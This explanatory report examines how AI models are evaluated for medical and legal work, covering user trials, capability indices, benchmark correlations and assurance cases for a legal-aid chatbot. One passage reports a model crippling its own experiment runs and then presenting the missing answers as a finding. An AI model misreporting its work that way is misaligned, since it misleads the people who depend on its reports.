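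Simulated cases leave much untested. A published case has a known diagnosis, but many patients who come in with a headache have nothing serious, and a system that looks for rare diseases could send them for needless scans. A real patient may also forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. EconoTimes notes that the study compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and that it didn't measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. The savings on tests are estimates. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently, but it has given no start date.

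### When members of the public ask

MAI-DxO selects its own questions, but people who consult an ordinary chatbot mostly have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searched the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's.

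Each person read one or two of ten scenarios, written as if the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and naming any one of them counted as correct. The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

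| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

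The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in judging the level of care needed, and people in all four tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

The first three rows of the table show two separate drops in performance. Models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they saw the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations, largely because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those.

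The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. At most about half of the users in these conversations went on to name one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. But some users coped well with such errors and steered the chatbot back to the point.

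### Tests that did not predict the failure

A developer could not have predicted this result from the usual tests. Bean and colleagues compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions with how well people did when they used that model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played a patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as the real people. They were also unnaturally consistent. Each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ran ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how hard real users found that scenario.

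This casts doubt on some of the legal evidence, because SG-LegalClarify, Immigration Bench and the test of referrals to local services all used simulated clients. Scores on these tests were often low, and scores with real clients could be lower still. The tests also grade the model's reply, not what the client does next, so they can't detect the second kind of loss.

The Oxford participants weren't ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The models are also at least two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

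Newer models know more medicine and can ask better questions, and MAI-DxO's results suggest that a system designed to ask questions can overcome the first loss. But in the 2026 Singapore test, models often asked nothing when facts were missing. Better knowledge also does little to reduce the second loss, since the Oxford models had often given the right answer already.

Trials with doctors suggest that the tool's design matters. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in one randomised trial, although the model did well on its own. A later trial, which revealed the case in stages and built GPT-4's support into the process, found a modest improvement.

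### Law students and court files

The clearest legal example of a useful design comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, which happens in 94% of debt cases there, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. The defendant isn't there to point out that the debt is too old or the amount is wrong, so court staff have to check. They get up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the creditor should have received less.

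The Stanford-led team worked with the court to build an assistant based on GPT-4.1. For each legal requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations and tables. A program then looks for each extract in the original file and discards any it can't find. Finally, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the remaining extracts, so the reader can check them on the page.

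In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed real case files with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training and with a limit of ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged requirements more accurately by 5.3 percentage points and spent 12.8 seconds less on each, about a quarter less time. Over seven requirements, this saved about a minute and a half per case.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
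|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant helped students most when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. Much of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the balance, they were right 30% of the time working alone and 57% of the time with the assistant.

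High accuracy can hide missed defects because most files meet most requirements. Only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a faulty record of ownership. Students missed three of the six in each group, even though their accuracy on that requirement was 93% with the assistant and 88% without it. Six reviews are too few to measure how well anyone finds such defects, but they matter far more than the other 198 to someone who wrongly loses a case because a defect was missed.

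Worledge and colleagues point out that court staff have more experience than students and less time per case. Students without the assistant also had a checklist, which may have helped them perform better than the court's usual process does. These differences could make the assistant's benefit larger or smaller in practice. The team suggests that a similar tool might help with eviction cases, where staff must read leases and rent records.

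Earlier trials found gains mainly in speed. Worledge and colleagues cite one by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in which GPT-4 helped 59 law students complete drafting assignments much faster, with little or no change in quality. In another, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 students legal complaints to read. When an AI system highlighted important passages, the students worked 30% faster without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. A plausible reason is that careful readers have to check a summary against the whole document, whereas highlights direct them to the original words.

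There is less evidence on invented content. The Los Angeles assistant searches the file for each quotation to keep out made-up ones, though it can still misread a genuine quotation. In 2024, Magesh and Surani measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools, not in the work of lawyers who use them. If lawyers caught four in five of the faulty answers, 3% to 7% of all answers would still mislead them. The true figure depends on how carefully lawyers check, so it can't be calculated from the tools' error rate alone.

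### Why a person can do better or worse than the model

A simple formula accounts for both the Oxford and the Los Angeles results:

final accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Here *a* is the share of cases in which the model correctly answers what the user typed, *k* is the share of those correct answers that the user keeps, and *c* is the share of wrong answers that the user corrects. A test of the model alone measures only *a*, and usually gives the model better information than users do.

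In Oxford, a fell because users left out symptoms, and k was low because they didn't recognise the right suggestion. In Los Angeles, the assistant read the complete file, so the students couldn't lower a by leaving something out. The citations made it easier to keep right answers and correct wrong ones. The assistant alone gave the right date of last payment 87% of the time, and students using it did so 88% of the time. If the students corrected 60% of its errors, they must also have overturned about 8% of its correct recommendations. Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

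The same model can therefore help one user and fail another. Suppose a model gives the right answer to 90% of messages about evictions. A housing lawyer who keeps 98% of the right answers and corrects half of the wrong ones is right in 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 93% of cases, better than the model alone. A tenant who keeps 90% of the right answers and corrects a tenth of the wrong ones is right in only 82% of cases.

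As models improve, reviewers find it harder to make their answers more accurate. If a model were right 99% of the time, the same lawyer's review would lower accuracy to about 97.5%. Out of 1,000 replies, she would fix five bad ones and spoil about 20 good ones. Her review could still be worthwhile if the five bad replies would have made tenants miss a hearing and the spoiled ones only led them to make an unnecessary phone call.

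## Does a general score predict results in a specialised field?

In that formula, choosing a better model mainly improves *a*, the share of cases the model answers correctly. Most offices can't measure *a* before they buy, so they estimate it from a general score. The score predicts *a* fairly well across models of all ages and sizes, but much less well among the few models an office would seriously consider.

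### How a capability index works

Benchmarks go out of date quickly because leading models come to score near the maximum. Older models score near zero on the newer tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no test that gives useful information about both. A capability index makes them comparable by linking tests through models that have scores on several of them. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

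The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope α, which describes how quickly scores rise as capability rises:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Rasch formula from HELM's adaptive testing, with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks. As before, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

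An example with invented numbers shows how the linking compares models that took different benchmarks. Suppose every slope is 0.1, and model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. By the formula, A's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 10 points below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 20 points harder. Suppose also that model B took only the easy benchmark, model C took only the hard one, and both scored 50%. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so C is 20 points more capable than B.

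Real scores are too noisy to fit together exactly, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for values that would make the observed scores plausible. This gives a range for each model, and the published ECI is the average of that range, with a 90% interval. The estimate uses only the scores, not a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference in capability between them.

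ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from scoring 20% to 80%. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. A model with an ECI of 166 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML. Near the middle of the scale, the steeper benchmark also has more influence on the index. If both were equally noisy, an ARC-AGI result would provide about seven times as much information about a model's capability, because information grows with the square of the slope. A benchmark's weight doesn't depend on how closely it resembles anyone's job.

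In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record index score of 174, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Scores can also change without any change to the model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts it at 166, probably because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results come in. A vendor who quotes an index score should therefore give its date.

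A single score also can't show where each model is strong. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, two points ahead of Fable 5.1, but was three points behind on a version built only from software engineering benchmarks. A software company that chose by the general index would have picked the weaker model for its purposes. The index is better suited to tracking progress over years, when the gaps are large, than to choosing between models with similar scores.

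### Why scores rise together

An index like this makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and they do. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-bench's hard subset. The rank correlation between two tasks averaged 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks that both involve looking up facts in a list of objects, and fell to 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying, which have little in common.

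Factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human intelligence, is a way of finding a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between scores on different tasks. When Kearns applied the standard version, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability".

Kearns doubts that the general score reflects an ability at all, because it correlated with model size (R² = 0.474), and larger models do better at nearly everything. Similarly, primary school children with bigger feet read better because both come with age, but within a single class shoe size barely predicts reading ability. Training date is a similar confounder for language models, since developers improve their data and methods every year and most skills improve as a result.

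The size of such an effect can be estimated with a partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that a third quantity z accounts for:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

If two tests correlated at 0.64 and each correlated at 0.7 with release date, the correlation between them with date held constant would be (0.64 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.29. When Kearns made a comparable adjustment for model size in the real data, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but models of equal size that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

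His stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion created by size, goes beyond his results. In his preferred model, which includes size, the dominant factor splits into several smaller ones, and the three largest explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But the factor split almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, when he left size out and changed only the scale of the scores, to allow for the way they flatten near 0% and 100%. The change of scale seems to have broken up the factor, and adding size made little difference.

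Kearns also tested prediction directly in the thesis. He set aside one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He then used the lower 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how they related to those abilities, and predicted the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error, lower 80% | Average squared error, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's ability estimates | 0.860 | 1.156 |
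| An older method of estimating abilities | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Both sets of ability estimates predicted results much better than model size did, so a model's scores on other tasks do help predict its score on a new one. All three methods did worse on the top 20% of models, the ones a buyer cares about. The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, and about 70% of the gap in the last column comes from one task, in which the model works out when someone could have gone somewhere. All the tasks are also short puzzles from the same collection, so predicting results on one from the rest is surely easier than predicting how well a model will research Virginia's commercial code.

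A newer model will probably be better at housing law than a three-year-old one, so an office deciding whether to replace its old model has little need to know why scores rise together. But this month's leading models are all about the same age, so the part of the correlation that comes from age doesn't help an office choose among them.

### A strong correlation that fades at the top

Selection experts know this problem as restriction of range. A university may find that entrance scores hardly predict the grades of its students, because it admitted only people with high scores. If a general score correlates with performance in a field at r over all models, and the spread (standard deviation) of general scores among the candidates is only a fraction u of the full spread, the correlation among the candidates is:

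r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation is 0.8 in the whole population and the candidates are a quarter as spread out, the formula gives a correlation among the candidates of 0.8 × 0.25 / √(0.36 + 0.04) = 0.32. It assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter all along the line.

Correlations are hard to act on, so the last column of the table below converts each one into the chance that whichever of two candidates has the higher general score is also better in the field. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

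| Spread of the candidates | Correlation | Chance that the higher general score picks the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Same as all models | 0.80 | 80% |
| Half | 0.55 | 69% |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 60% |
| A tenth | 0.13 | 54% |

When the candidates' general scores cover only a tenth of the spread, choosing by general score is barely better than choosing at random. The starting correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and a generous one compared with the average of 0.64 among Kearns's puzzles. A low correlation does little harm if the candidates are also nearly equal in the specialised field. It does more harm when models with similar general scores differ widely at the job, as they did in legal research.

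### Different tests, different winners

The legal benchmarks of autumn 2026 can be compared with three broader measures. The first is Epoch AI's index. The second is a rival index that ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The third is GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields including law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare recent models.

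| Test | Date (2026) | First place |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 1 October | Claude Fable 5 |
| Immigration Bench | 28 October | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Legal Research Bench | 5 November | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Harvey's private tasks | 19 November | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Access to Justice Benchmark | November | Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | November | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied |
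| Artificial Analysis's index | November | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| GDPx | 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra |

No model came first on more than one of the five legal tests. But the table exaggerates how much the tests disagree. Fable 5.2 came out too late for the October tables, not every tester had access to every model, and some of the leads were well within the margin of error. A list of winners also leaves out most of the ranking, so a model that drops from first to second looks the same as one that drops to last.

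Rank correlations use the whole order. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Five models already compared on both LegalBench and Legal Research Bench provide an example.

| Model | Rank on LegalBench | Rank on Legal Research Bench | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
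| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. With only five models, this is very weak evidence. Two random orders would agree at least this well about a third of the time, and only identical or exactly opposite orders would be statistically significant by the usual standard. The five models are also not a random sample, and they span less than four points on LegalBench, so restriction of range would lower the measured correlation even if the underlying relationship were strong.

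The general index and LegalBench agree much better, at least for the four models whose scores on both are easy to match. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and scores 86.02% on Vals AI's LegalBench table, while GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 162 and scores 86.97%. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both have an ECI of 166, and they score 88.51% and 88.30%. The rank correlation is 0.95, the highest possible given the tie. However, these four models cover a wide range of ability, which makes it easier for the rankings to agree. Fable 5.1 is 16 points above GPT-5 on the index, most of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but only about two and a half points above it on LegalBench.

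General scores do not match the results on Harvey's drafting tasks. Fable 5.2 scores eight points higher on Epoch AI's index than Gemini 4 Argon's October value, but it passed 5% of the tasks, while Argon passed 27%. Harvey's tools may have caused the poor results, but a law firm that bought Fable with those tools would still get them.

The published leaders alone are not enough to calculate a correlation for Immigration Bench or the referral test. Finance would help show whether law is unusual. Vals AI has a finance benchmark, Finance Agent, but a comparison would need scores for the same versions of the same models. Anyone with access to the full tables could do the analysis in an afternoon, ideally with 20 or more models and separate figures for the top ten.

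General rankings also leave out speed and cost, which help decide whether a model is usable. At the maximum setting, which produced its first-place score, Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to begin an answer, according to Artificial Analysis, and each task in the index costs $26.54. It ranks last of 73 models on cost. A tenant using a phone would give up before the answer began. The office would probably run the model at a faster setting, and the headline score doesn't apply to that setting.

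### Predicting one question at a time

Even if the averages were perfectly correlated, the legal-aid office wouldn't know which messages its chatbot would get wrong. Another approach is to predict success on each question from what answering it requires.

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, is the best-known method of this kind. A language model rates each test question on a set of scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. The tester then uses results on the rated questions to find the level of each demand at which the model being tested starts to fail. This gives a profile of abilities instead of a single number, and a program can compare the profile with the demands of a new question to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly.

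Suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 of 5 but specialist knowledge only up to level 3. If a tenant asks what "notice to quit" means, the model should be reliable, because the question needs little of either. Another tenant asks whether her notice still counts after the landlord accepted part of the rent. Her question may need only level 3 reasoning, but the rule is specialised and could require level 4 knowledge, so the office might send it to a lawyer. A general score would predict the same chance of success on both questions.

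The approach is attractive for specialised work because an office could rate a few hundred of its own messages without writing answers to them. One weakness is that a language model produces the ratings, and it may fail to detect a hard legal issue in a short question. Another is that the knowledge scale runs from common to rare, while models in law often fail on rules that are simple but new, as on Immigration Bench, so a question about a form that changed in March may look easy on every scale.

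### General models against specialised ones

The best argument for relying on general scores is that models with higher general scores keep getting higher scores in specialised fields too. Vals AI's LegalBench table includes several generations of models from the same developers.

| Developer | Successive models | LegalBench scores |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon | 84.32%, 87.03%, 87.40%, 88.30% |
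| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 5 | 84.60%, 85.30%, 85.25%, 86.97% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | 86.02%, 85.68%, 86.04%, 86.52%, 86.97% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 84.46%, 85.97%, 86.31%, 84.39% |

The score rose in ten of the 13 steps from one model to the next, and two of the three falls were about a third of a point or less. The gains are far larger on legal research, where Gemini 4 Argon scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of these models is a legal product. General systems also perform comparably to legal products, as ChatGPT did in Vals AI's 2025 comparison.

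On this view, a firm that pays for a specialised model buys an advantage that the next general release may erase. But the third fall in the table is a reason not to take any single release on trust. Grok 4.7 scored almost two points lower on LegalBench than Grok 4.6, much as Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell on legal research.

Domain training still changes rankings. In November 2026, Harvey's model, Tenet, finished nine percentage points above Kimi K3, the general model it was trained from. That is about 11 more passes on the 120 private tasks, and it put Tenet in second place. Kimi K3's score on a general index would not have predicted this gain, because that score would be the same whether or not Harvey trained the model for law.

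Harvey also found that most of Tenet's scores on non-legal tests rose, which makes it harder to tell whether the result reflects legal or general skill. If practice at long legal assignments also improves work outside law, Tenet probably learned some general habits, such as reading every file in a folder and checking a document before handing it over. Developers of general models can train for these habits too. Gemini 4 Argon, the top model in Vals AI's own November results, is a general model.

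The evidence favours general models for explaining law, but it favours specialised products for work that depends on a particular format, toolset or collection of documents. There are too few comparisons to establish how long a specialised advantage lasts, and vendors on both sides produced several of them.

### From general ability to paid work

A buyer also needs to know whether the best model is good enough. To test this, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models 11 tasks from their own workplace, the organisation that publishes the index. The tasks included designing a chart, planning research and drafting short articles. They graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

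Hong and colleagues count this as failure because an editor would have rejected or returned every piece. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. A legal tool would make a similar mistake if it failed to open half of a tenant's documents and then reported that she had no evidence.

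The next models also fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met it in November, including the two at the top of the general index. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a narrow sample, and the staff who wrote the standard also judged the work. But those staff know what the job requires, which the designers of a broad benchmark rarely do.

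Freelance work shows a similar gap on a larger scale. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, audio and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. When the index first appeared, the best system completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Rapid general progress did carry over to paid work, but from a very low base. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are two points apart on LegalBench, but Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects.

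OpenAI's GDPval covers more of the economy, with 44 occupations, including lawyers, from the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The tasks are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions are, but the comparisons, like the law professors' verdicts, show only which of two pieces of work is better.

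This helps to explain why two sources can describe the same model so differently. OpenAI promises "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in a heading of *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, while Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch AI's standards. OpenAI is selling the model, and the two sources were also considering different tasks and standards. A buyer needs to know which industry's standards OpenAI means and who judged whether the outputs met them.

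The choice of fields also matters. Kan and colleagues chose fields for GDPx where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. They think it would be a mistake to select fields by share of GDP, because AI's effects are so unevenly distributed. They deliberately left out government and real estate. That is reasonable for people who track the frontier of AI, but it removes two of the fields closest to the work of a public office that deals with landlords. GDPx does cover law, but its 206 tasks are spread over 11 fields, an average of fewer than 19 each. If a model passed half of 19 legal tasks, the standard error would be 11 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra led overall but did badly in software engineering, one of the 11 fields.

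Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But when the same model was asked to design a graphic from examples of the house style, it included so much information that the result was unusable.

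## What evidence would justify relying on a model for a particular job?

Epoch AI's staff can spot a bad chart and discard it, but a tenant asking about her eviction may not know when an answer is bad. The legal-aid office therefore needs stronger evidence than Epoch AI did, and it should decide in advance how much would be enough. Engineers who build dangerous systems face a similar decision and set out their reasons in an assurance case.

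### Claims, evidence and objections

The best-known kind of assurance case is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces to the nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, health services and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. A safety case argues that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, so a case that a car is safe to drive on roads doesn't show that it is safe to drive across a field. Engineers start writing the safety case when they start developing the system, and they keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

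The document justifying reliance on a model states a claim, presents the evidence, explains why the evidence supports the claim, and lists the conditions under which the claim no longer holds. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which applies this method to robots, recommends naming the model version, the tasks and the acceptable risk, and listing the changes that would require new tests. A vendor's benchmark score usually comes without such a list, so a buyer can't tell when the score no longer applies.

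*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models write a safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and have an independent third party review it. The office's document could be far shorter, but it would need outside review just as much, because the people who write an assurance case often want the project to go ahead.

Engineers guard against this bias by recording defeaters, which are specific reasons why the argument might fail. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One claim in the collider's safety argument relied on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. A language model generated the defeater that the protection could fail if the monitor did. The engineers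 would then need evidence that the monitor is reliable, or a narrower claim. The office might likewise rely on one employee to keep all the chatbot's eviction documents up to date. If she is on leave when the legislature changes the notice period, every answer about that period will be wrong.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers dismissed a defeater and what they assumed. If the office decides not to worry about an employee's leave because a colleague covers for her, a later manager can see from the record what to check when that colleague resigns. The paper also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures to look rigorous. A board should be wary of an assurance case that concludes with "97% confidence" without showing how the number was reached.

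### The office's claim

"The chatbot is safe for tenants" is too vague to test. A testable claim might have these parts.

| Part of the claim | The office's version |
|---|---|
| Users | Adults who rent from a private landlord and write in English or Spanish |
| Questions | What an eviction notice means, what deadline applies and where to get help |
| Jurisdiction | The law of one state and the rules of its courts, on a stated date |
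| Tolerated error rate | A serious error on fewer than 1 in 100 questions |
| Fallback | A housing lawyer replies the same working day to anything the chatbot can't handle |
| System | The exact model version, instructions and documents that the office tested |
| Lapse | After 12 months, or sooner if the law or the system changes or reviewers find too many errors |

The office has to define a serious error before grading starts. It might be a reply that could lead a tenant to miss a deadline, leave a home she could have kept, or give up a defence. Leaving out a court date would count as much as getting it wrong. The board has to choose and defend the limit of 1 in 100, because no statistical method can determine it.

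The claim also excludes tenants in subsidised housing, who often have extra protections, and people whose landlords have already changed the locks, who need a lawyer immediately. One of the five sub-claims the office has to support is that the chatbot recognises these people and passes them on.

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would serve | Where a public benchmark helps |
|---|---|---|
| Replies state local law correctly | Housing lawyers grade replies to real messages | Ruling out models that are weak on housing statutes |
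| The chatbot asks for missing facts | Pairs of messages, one complete and one with a fact removed | Showing which models tend to answer too soon |
| Hard cases reach a lawyer in time | A trial of the whole hand-off, including the lawyer's reply | Hardly at all |
| Tenants understand the replies | Tenants say what they would do next, and by when | Not at all |
| The office controls updates | A log of versions, and a fixed set of questions to rerun after each change | Giving early warning that a new version is worse |

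A few of these tests are easy to run. The office could show replies to 30 tenants and ask each what they would do and by what date. If 27 answered correctly, the share of all tenants who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. That range is too wide to support a strict claim, but if the other three misread the same sentence, that is reason enough to rewrite it. To prepare for model updates, the office can ask the vendor for advance notice and a fixed model version, and rerun its own questions even when the vendor reports no change.

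The office also needs to test complete conversations, from the tenant's first message to what she decides to do, because error rates that look acceptable in separate tests of the sub-claims can add up. Suppose wrong law, missing facts, failed hand-offs and misunderstood replies each cause a serious error on just under 1% of questions. Each rate is within the office's limit, but together the errors could affect almost 4% of questions, nearly four times that limit.

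### How many test cases are enough?

Imagine that the office tests 300 representative cases and finds no serious errors. This doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the chatbot makes a serious error with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is:

chance of a clean test = (1 − p)ⁿ

A chatbot with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors in 300 cases. With a higher error rate, the chance is even smaller. A test of 300 cases that finds no errors therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

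| Cases | Serious errors found | Rate supported at 95% confidence | Errors at that rate in 20,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Below 3% | 600 |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1% | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | Below 1.6% | 320 |
| 300 | 2 | Below 2.1% | 420 |
| 3,000 | 0 | Below 0.1% | 20 |

The last column assumes that tenants ask 20,000 questions a year. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, 20 of those questions would get a seriously wrong answer. The percentages are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower, but the office can't assume that it is.

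Better evidence quickly takes more expert time. If two lawyers each spend ten minutes on a case, 300 cases take 100 hours. The 3,000 cases needed to support an error rate of 1 in 1,000 take 1,000 hours, more than half a working year for one person.

A chatbot that meets the limit can also fail a test that allows no serious errors. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it would get through 300 cases without a serious error only 22% of the time. The office could plan a larger test that allows a few errors. To support the same 1% limit, it would need about 473 cases if it allowed one error and about 628 if it allowed two. It must choose the plan before it starts, because adding cases until the result looks good would make the limit meaningless.

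If the lawyers find an error about notice periods and staff correct the chatbot's instructions, an error-free result on the same 300 cases shows only that the correction worked on those cases. The office needs to test the chatbot on new cases to support a claim about how it will perform for future tenants.

The calculation covers only errors that the lawyers grading the test notice. If they miss a third of the serious errors, finding none in 300 cases supports a serious error rate below 1.5% rather than 1%.

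### Unrepresentative and related cases

The office's old emails could supply test cases, but the people who wrote them may differ from those who will use a chatbot at midnight. Suppose a tenth of the chatbot's users live in subsidised housing, although the claim excludes them. If the chatbot fails to pass them on and makes a serious error on 20% of their questions, those errors alone bring the overall rate of serious errors to 2%. A perfect score on a test of 300 cases, all from private tenants, would not reveal this.

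One remedy is to test small groups separately when their members have the most to lose. Each group needs its own 300 cases to support the same limit, so the office can't do this for every group. For some groups, it would be cheaper to send every member to a lawyer.

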